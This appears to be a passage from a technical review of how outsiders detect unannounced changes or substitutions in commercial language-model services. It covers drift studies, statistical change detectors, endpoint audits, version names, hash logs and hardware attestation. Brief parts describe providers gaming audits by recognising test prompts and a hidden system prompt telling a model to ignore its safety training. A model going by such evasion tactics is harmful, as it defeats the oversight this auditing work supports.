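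Both projects used the API, but *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used the public chat windows. It tested five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from -5 to +5 and 15 possible reforms on a scale from 1 to 5. The second run each day measured how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated almost immediately.

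Most of the time, little changed. For the Google and Anthropic configurations, scores for the presidential actions differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points between two runs on the same day, and by 0.46 to 0.62 points between runs 25 days apart. Part of the extra difference probably comes from the order of the items, which Vasilyev reshuffled every day. But three changes in the services stood out:

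- **Mistral:** On September 27, the chatbot's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from about 4 to 3 on a five-point scale and stayed there. Mistral's release notes had described a new version of the product that would reach accounts in phases from September 14. In the chat window, the main sign was a renamed option.
- **Claude Sonnet 5:** On six days in September, the model gave August 2026 instead of January 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less disputed. Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
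- **Claude Opus 5:** On five days between September 15 and 21, the model gave far more neutral scores. At its "high" effort setting, the share of zeros rose from 0.3% on the other days before September 22 to 8%. The episode ended on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and its cause is unknown.

Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after looking at the data, which may make them look more unusual than they were. A fairer comparison of all days before the release with all days from the release onward still showed significant differences on 11 of 12 measures.

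Longer series of tests have found both slow and sudden changes. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), whose work Vasilyev summarizes, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions weekly for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often around new releases. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months with identical questions about band gaps, which affect how well materials conduct electricity. On November 20, 2024, the size of the typical error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day. The paper attributes this shift to an update it calls undocumented, although it cites OpenAI for the update's date. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also recorded drift under an unchanged model identifier, and treats the date of a test as part of what the test measures.

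For safety behavior, the most striking change is still the reversal in GPT-5's replies to delusional users between August and October 2025, which rests on two measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes that study, Chen and colleagues' study and several others for not stating the smallest change they could have detected. This omission matters most when a study finds no change, because the model may have been stable or the test may have been too crude. Chen and colleagues did at least measure some of the noise. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its opinion answers between March and June, whereas a single version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of the questions when asked twice.

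### Changes that labs made by accident

Some of the best evidence on unannounced changes comes from labs' own accounts of their mistakes. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes notices about two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between August 5 and September 4, and the other affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, listed it as resolved on September 17.

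Anthropic's postmortem described three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. According to Briefly's copy of that article, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic blamed "infrastructure bugs alone" and denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. If so, the same weights were producing worse answers. Outsiders could observe the worse answers, but they have only Anthropic's word for its explanation and denial.

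In the spring of 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
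| System prompt instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic had told users about the first change in a message inside the product. The company said none of the three changes affected the API. If that is right, even a good test run through the API that spring would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own tests at first. The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ (2026) reported that employees had been using different builds of the product from those the public used. OpenAI's tests had also missed GPT-4o's flattery a year earlier. A lab's failure to find a problem is therefore weak evidence that users don't have one.

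One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code toward editing straight away. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's account, though the account does not confirm all her claims. Saved sessions provide a baseline even when nobody planned to collect one, but they are weaker evidence than repeated prompts because the work itself may have changed over the same period.

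### What a series needs before it can check a fix

Someone has to start the series of measurements before the lab announces the fix. Chen and colleagues could test the March version in the summer because OpenAI still offered it through the API, but a consumer app usually doesn't let users return to an earlier version. Testers therefore have to choose what to measure before anyone knows which behavior will cause the next scandal. A broad, permanent series would help, but it is expensive. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly runs on two OpenAI models and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees, and that repeating each query to measure random variation could multiply this by a hundred.

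The prompts and everything else about the measurement have to stay the same. AI Watchman fixed the exact revision of each Wikipedia page, but on August 15, 2025 it began to shorten long texts and retry them after a refusal, which could lower the refusal rate without any change in the model. GPT-5 also phrased its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that AI Watchman needed an almost completely new list of phrases to detect them. With the old list, it would have reported a fall in refusals that was partly due to the change in wording. Testers who save the full answers can regrade old and new ones by the same method.

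How often to sample depends on how precisely the tester needs to date the change. AI Watchman's rounds take about ten days each and start two weeks apart, so it can't separate a fix from another update released in the same two weeks. Daily sampling can, but only if each day's sample is large enough to be informative. At 30 answers a day, a tester who needs 300 on each side of a fix has to sample for ten days before it and ten days after, with no other changes to the system during that time.

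The baseline also has to be long enough to show what is normal. Suppose Anthropic had announced on September 22, 2026 that it had made Opus 5 less evasive. A tester who had started on September 15 and pooled the week's answers would have found a clear improvement after the announcement and credited the fix. But Vasilyev's daily record shows that the model had already given its usual scores on September 13, 14, 17 and 20, so the improvement was a return to normal.

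## How can an outsider detect that a model has changed?

An outsider can check only whether the service has changed, not whether its answers are good, which is cheaper than running behavioral tests permanently. If this check costs a few cents, the outsider can keep it running on many models and save the expensive tests for when something changes.

A model picks its words partly at random, so each answer to a prompt is one draw from a distribution of possible answers. The tester collects some answers yesterday and some today, then uses a two-sample test to judge whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. To do this, the tester assumes that nothing changed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability, called the p-value, is below the accepted false alarm rate, usually 5%, the tester reports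 a change.

The simpler test of checking whether the answers are identical doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services hosting two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They set the services to always choose the most likely next word. The answers never exactly matched the ones the same models gave on the researchers' own machines, because small differences in hardware and software can change which word is most likely.

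### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference between two sets of answers with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are two answers from yesterday's distribution P, y and y′ are two answers from today's distribution Q, and 𝔼 means the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple k that counts the positions where both answers have the same character or word piece. The MMD is the average similarity within yesterday's answers, plus the average similarity within today's, minus twice the average similarity between the two days. If nothing changed, it should be close to zero.

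Suppose a tester asks a model four times each day for an animal with a three-letter name. Yesterday it answered cat, cat, cat, cow, and today it answered dog, dog, dog, cat. On average, a pair of yesterday's answers has the same letter in 2 of the three positions, a pair of today's answers in 1.5, and a pair with one answer from each day in 0.8125. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the two same-day averages minus twice the cross-day average, or 2 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.8125 = 1.875.

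To find out whether 1.875 is large, the tester shuffles the eight answers between the two days and recalculates the MMD. There are 70 ways to split the answers into two groups of four, and 10 of these give an MMD of at least 1.875, so the p-value is 14%. Even a switch from mostly cats to mostly dogs is therefore not significant with four answers a day. With forty answers a day in the same proportions, the evidence would be overwhelming.

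Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that had a hidden watermark in their output or were quantized. Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and slightly alters its answers.

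Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to announced fixes. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, a little further on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia snippets. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. Retraining a model to flatter users less will therefore probably also change how it continues Wikipedia text, so a tester can notice the update without guessing which behavior the lab will fix next.

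In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial API endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models made by Meta. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed both from Meta's weights at full precision and from the same weights at a commonly used lower precision. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

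Testers can use Llama's published weights as a trustworthy reference. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of GPT or Claude, so testers have to use each service's earlier answers instead. The same test then shows whether the service has changed since those answers, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

### Reading the odds on one token

A dollar per audit adds up for someone who wants to check hundreds of endpoints every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost about a thousandfold by using numbers that some APIs return along with the text. Before a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs. The method works as follows:

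1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens (usually 5 to 20 of them). Repeat this, for example once an hour.
2. Average each token's logprob over an earlier period and over a later one. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing one can't be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.
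4. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

One token is enough because logprobs contain much more information than text. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 60% to 61%. A tester who sees only which token the model picks would need about 38,000 answers from before the update and another 38,000 from after it for an 80% chance of noticing. The logprob, however, moves from −0.511 to −0.494 in every response. Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester has to average some of them, but far fewer than 38,000.

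The prompt can be meaningless because fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities after almost any text. When Chauvin and colleagues tried longer prompts, detection improved by only about one percentage point.

To measure how small a change logprob tracking can detect, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models. They then calculated how often a test gave a changed copy a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 50%. Logprob tracking scored 91.5% and model equality testing 67%. Logprob tracking could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single conversation. It had more trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. All five models were far smaller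 than the ones for which labs announce fixes.

The main obstacle is access. In 2025, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned logprobs. These included all of xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that returned none in March 2025. Providers can also withdraw access that the method needs. Within an hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted them.

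### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that gets much of the same sensitivity from text alone. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the likeliest token. A small change in the weights then usually has no visible effect, because the likeliest token is far enough ahead to remain the likeliest. But it can change the output on "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied.

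These prompts are so sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences between tokens' scores. If two tokens' raw scores differ by g, then at temperature T the model chooses the higher-scoring one over the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). When the scores are equal, this is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update moves the scores apart by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability rises to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. An answer that used to vary between requests is now almost always the same, and a tester can see that in a handful of requests.

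Exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen, are common in practice, probably because computers round the scores and identical requests produce slightly different scores. To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most of the services, Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find one. They then sampled five border inputs 50 times each as a baseline. Every later check took three more samples of each, or 15 one-token requests.

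At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. In tests on nine small models, B3IT gave a changed copy a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the best other method that used only text. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT did so 87% of the time.

Reasoning models are harder to monitor this way because they write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and each token of it costs money and adds variation. Chauvin and colleagues switched the reasoning off where they could. Otherwise they paid for a limited amount of it and looked at its first word. Two Amazon endpoints hid the reasoning, so the researchers had nothing to compare there. They found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had chosen the endpoints partly for their low prices, so the result may not carry over to the labs' most expensive models.

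### What the cheap monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, comparing each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses OpenAI's snapshots as a fixed reference.

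Nobody outside the companies knows when they made changes, so the false alarm rate for these counts is unknown. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, which should exclude nearly all noise but probably also some real changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

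Outsiders could confirm one of the changes that B3IT detected. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company began redirecting requests for that model to a different one, twice the size, on January 29, 2026. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin still calls the redirect silent, because software that requested the old model kept receiving answers under the old name.

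A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every hour will produce about 438 false alarms a year. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) address this by adding up the evidence from successive tests and reporting a change only when the total passes a threshold. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours. When they altered a model of their own, the monitor detected a new version, a quantized version and new serving software at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

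In tests of live services, Leshin and colleagues found that Kimi K2 was completely stable in November 2025 when hosted by Moonshot, the company that made it. When DeepInfra hosted the model, nearly every check triggered an alarm. Constant alarms make it impossible to tell when a fix shipped, so a sensitive monitor is useful only on a service that is otherwise stable.

### Mixed models and honest differences

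A service may also send some requests to one model and the rest to another. A dishonest host might do this to save money, and a lab does it whenever it releases an update in phases. If a tenth of the answers come from the new model, the MMD is a hundredth of what it would be if they all did, because it is a squared distance. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized version of a large Llama model, model equality testing detected the substitution no more often than its 5% false alarm rate.

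*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running the genuine version of an open-weight model. The tester sends the service 100 ordinary user prompts, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt from the genuine weights. The tester then scores every answer based on how unlikely its tokens are under the genuine model, and ranks the service's answer to each prompt among the tester's own 100. If the service is running the genuine model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 should fall in each tenth. If a different model wrote some of them, too many will usually land in one part of the ranking. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and none is repeated, a host would find it hard to recognize the test and send those requests to the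 genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's power over all levels of substitution, from none to complete. Its average power to detect a heavily quantized version of Google's Gemma 2 9B was 39%, compared with 21% for MMD. No method reliably detected lightly quantized versions of Gemma or Mistral. The rank test's average power was much higher, 86% to 90%, for detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training.

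A harmless difference can look like a new model. On one service hosting Mistral 7B, MMD reported a change in every test, while the rank test rarely did. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD reported a change in only 21% of tests.

Hosts also differ in more important settings. They choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such choices from real substitution. They reason that a setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that remain odd after correcting for that shift. They use the genuine weights to score how many standard deviations more surprising each answer is than a typical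 one. They then find the single temperature at which the scores balance out to about zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and count the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, they run the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and take the strictest result.

API-TAIL's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% share of substituted answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. Mei and colleagues held adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank test to the same standard, and neither detected a 10% share at all.

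API-TAIL did worst in the case most like an announced fix, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, Qwen, served by its own developer. In long answers, the method detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older version. A tester checking a fix also doesn't always want to ignore settings. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt, and a method that filtered out the effects of such an edit would have missed that change.

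API-TAIL and the rank test both need the model's weights, which rules them out for GPT, Claude and Grok. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, which checks closed models sold through resellers against the lab's official API. The tester asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, where it often repeats one particular answer, right or wrong, that other models don't give. After collecting a few hundred such questions, the tester measures how often the official API's answers differ from its earlier ones, and checks whether the reseller's answers differ from those more often.

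Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price tier or a cheaper one. When Fang and colleagues varied the role prompts, temperatures and supporting documents, it raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the genuine model, while model equality testing raised 29. In a test of 28 reseller endpoints, it flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude. But this robustness probably makes it the wrong method for detecting a behavioral fix, because an update that makes a model less flattering would not obviously change its answers about obscure numbers.

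*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tests resellers, but with simpler questions, such as asking for a random choice from a list of numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others, and 250 requests were usually enough to tell one model from another. In this test, a changed configuration could cause an alarm even when the model was the same.

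### Where the methods fail

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, plus earlier answers or the weights | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year for hourly sampling | Most quantized and watermarked models, with ten answers per prompt | 5% by design, but 29 of 30 under changed settings |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | Unknown on live services |
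| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning, in most cases | Unknown on live services |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and the weights | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers generated locally | Hidden jailbreak prompts and some heavy quantization | 6–9% on different hardware |
| API-TAIL | Text and the weights | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics chip | A 10% share of another model's answers, in most cases | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |
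| Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting | Text and a trusted official API | Up to $0.67 per audit, after setup | Replacement by another model | 0 of 30 under changed settings |

The annual costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The last two columns come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank methods whose results are close.

Cai and colleagues are the most skeptical of methods that use only text. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model its name reveals at most its family, and a system prompt can make it give the wrong name. Quantization barely changes benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A provider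 that recognizes a test prompt can also answer it with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else.

Cai and colleagues considered logprobs the strongest evidence available from software. However, the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", finds that random variation in live services defeats logprob methods, and recommends secure hardware instead. Logprob tracking succeeded despite this variation because it makes a different comparison. Cai and colleagues wanted to know whether a service was running the advertised model, so they had to compare its logprobs with those of a reference copy, possibly on different hardware. Logprob tracking compares a service's logprobs with its own recent ones, and averaging removes much of the variation. An outsider checking an announced fix mostly needs this second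 kind of comparison.

Cai and colleagues also assumed that the provider was trying to hide a substitution. A lab that announces a fix wants people to know something changed, so it has little reason to disguise the update. But it may have a reason to do well on prompts it knows outsiders use. So testers can run the change detector openly, but should keep the prompts that measure the behavior private.

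### A date without a cause

If a monitor detects no change after a lab announces a fix, the fix may still have shipped. The cheapest methods send only a single letter or a few meaningless characters. These would not trigger a router that redirects only distressed users or a safety classifier that blocks only sexualized images, so the monitor could miss a working fix in either place. The monitors also run on the API, so they could miss a change that a lab made only in its app.

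A monitor can show when a change happened, but not why. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. The change was real, but it wasn't a new version or a safety fix. Miao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their test, which can't tell a substituted model from an added search tool or some other change in how the service runs.

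The size of a change also doesn't show whether it was an improvement. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in how many problems each solved. The MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs gave very different answers but had similar scores because the two endpoints failed in different ways. A chatbot could likewise replace one bad way of answering a suicidal user with another, and a change detector would register a large shift.

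Knowing the date of a change can still help. GPT-5's replies to delusional users improved between August and October 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI knows on which day. If an hourly check of the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" had raised an alarm on October 3, the date would have tied the improvement much more closely to OpenAI's announcement. The graded conversations would still have been the only evidence that the replies improved, because a hardware change that day could have set off the same alarm.

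## Can an outsider establish which version is being served?

A change detector can show when a model was updated, but it can't identify the version now being served or show that the lab tested it. A lab's published figures describe only the version it measured. To apply OpenAI's 65% figure to the ChatGPT on their phones, users need a way to verify that the version OpenAI serves is the one it evaluated.

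In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) formalize the problem by writing r(i; c) = s, meaning that a model name i leads to a configuration s in a context c. The context includes the date, the user's region and the type of account, and the configuration is the whole deployed system, not just the weights. A name is stable over a set of contexts if it leads to the same configuration in all of them. If it isn't stable, a safety result may be true of the version someone tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the version they are using.

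### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for this link in public documents and through ordinary API access. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that serve their own models, and four more about seven hosts. One person collected more than 270 pieces of evidence and did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample.

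| What the company publishes or makes possible | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on how existing models' behavior has changed | 3 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact API version behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API answer to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |
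| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI had the most points (23 of 37) and Meta the fewest (8). But even OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 leaves a gap. It gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which of them, if either, is the snapshot developers can request as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An outsider could make a reasonable guess, but would still have only OpenAI's word that the snapshot runs with the weights, prompt and classifiers the company tested. OpenAI's usage policies don't help either, because they cover the whole service and not a particular version.

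Anthropic came closest. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API, except that some figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest score among several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic a zero for matching an API answer to an evaluation, because customers can't verify the model name that Anthropic attaches to an answer. This is stricter than their written definition, which requires only that an outsider can trace an answer to an evaluation using public information, and which Anthropic would arguably meet. The stricter reading is more useful for checking a fix, though, because the purpose of the check is to test the lab's own claims.

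*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and also found no complete chain. The two reviews probably cover many of the same companies, so their agreement is mainly a check on the scoring. In four small tests of live services, the ICML study found that behavior varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within a single deployment, and over time. It could not trace these differences to a cause because nothing linked the behavior to a specific version.

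### Names that outlast models

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* names and dates each one, so they were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. On September 22, 2025, for example, the company moved the alias to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and announced that the new version mixed Chinese and English less often. An outsider checking that fix knew which behavior was supposed to change, in which version and on what day. But the alias no longer gave access to the old version for comparison.

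DeepSeek announced that it would retire the alias in July 2026, but the models behind its newer names can also change. The name "deepseek-v4-flash" pointed to a preview model in April, to a further-trained version from July 31, and from September 10 to V4.1 Flash, which is not V4. The July update changed the API but not the app or website.

OpenAI provides less information about its closest equivalent. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the alias "chat-latest" points to the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses, and its only listed snapshot is "chat-latest" itself. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to "chat-latest" on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, in nearly identical words, without naming a version or describing a change in behavior. If one of these updates contained a safety fix, an outsider could learn only its date.

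A lab can also ship a fix under a model name that appears to refer to a single, unchanging version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later repaired a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single snapshot for the company's larger model, also without a date. Astra returns no logprobs and does not let users set the temperature, which rules out two of the cheapest ways to detect a change, logprob tracking and B3IT.

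OpenAI's older API returns a more detailed label, called a system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's answers.

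They conclude that even a dated name does not correspond to a constant configuration. That is literally true, but many of the fingerprints may reflect server differences that hardly affect the answers. Earlier logprob tracking found no change over more than four months in GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot, one of the six names. Either way, outsiders can't use a fingerprint that changes this often to confirm that a fix has shipped. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

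Third-party hosts make it harder to tell which version is being served. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, discloses how precisely it stores each model's weights. Retirement dates also differ. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. So if a lab addresses a problem by retiring an old model, a host's customers may still have the problem for months.

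### Hashes, commitments and public logs

A more reliable name would change automatically whenever the model did. A cryptographic hash function can produce one by turning a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Even for a very large model, computing the hash takes very little computation compared with running the model.

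The host Replicate already identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. No other company in the scorecard does this. But checking a hash requires the file, and Replicate's customers only send prompts and receive text, so they have to trust that the company ran the deployment whose hash it displays. Abraham and Bucknall therefore overstate what the hash allows when they write that an evaluator who records it can later verify that Replicate is serving a bit-identical version.

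A lab that keeps its weights secret can still publish their hash next to the results in its system card. This is called a commitment, because the lab can't later substitute other weights without changing the hash. An auditor with access to the weights can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. A system prompt is short enough that an outsider might guess the wording and check the guess against the hash, so the lab should add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it and reveal the number only to auditors.

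The lab could still quietly replace an old commitment or backdate a new one. An append-only log makes this detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,e_n)$$

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining the two pieces of text. Suppose OpenAI had logged its system prompt edit on the Sunday of the GPT-4o rollback and the restored weights on the Monday. If it later altered Sunday's entry, Sunday's hash and every hash after it would change, and anyone who had saved a later hash would notice. Independent observers need to keep copies and compare them, because otherwise the lab could show different logs to different people. Web browsers already use public logs, with a more efficient structure, to check the certificates that identify websites.

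A log proves that the lab recorded a version by a certain time, but not that the lab served that version to anyone. It would still strengthen the evidence from a change detector, since an alarm on the same day as a log entry would be much less likely to have an unrelated cause.

### Attestation by secure hardware

To prove what actually ran, the evidence has to come from the machine that produced the answer. Attestation does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A service could use it as follows:

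1. The lab publishes the hashes of the weights and serving software that it tested.
2. A server loads both into the protected area. The hardware hashes the software, and the software hashes the weights.
3. The software creates a signing key. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes and the public half of that key, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The software signs each answer together with the prompt.
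5. The user's device checks both signatures and compares the hashes in the report with the published ones.

If everything matches, the answer came from a machine that had loaded exactly those files. The user doesn't need to see the weights.

Cai and colleagues write that hardware attestation moves trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. Someone also has to inspect the serving software, since a signed program could forward some prompts to another model. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to verify model hashes. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. This limitation is serious here because companies usually buy the technology to protect their data from the cloud company that owns the machines, whereas a lab that announces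 a fix may own the machines itself and have physical access to them.

An AI provider can reduce the amount of trusted hardware by having an ordinary graphics chip do the heavy computation and checking its results inside a small protected area. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference (2026)* describes such a design for attention, the step in which a model relates the words in a text to one another. Checks like this often use a shortcut for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. If the graphics chip reports that A times B equals C, the protected area picks a secret random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than recomputing C, and a wrong result will almost certainly fail. The user still has to trust the maker of the protected area, but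 not the maker of the graphics chip.

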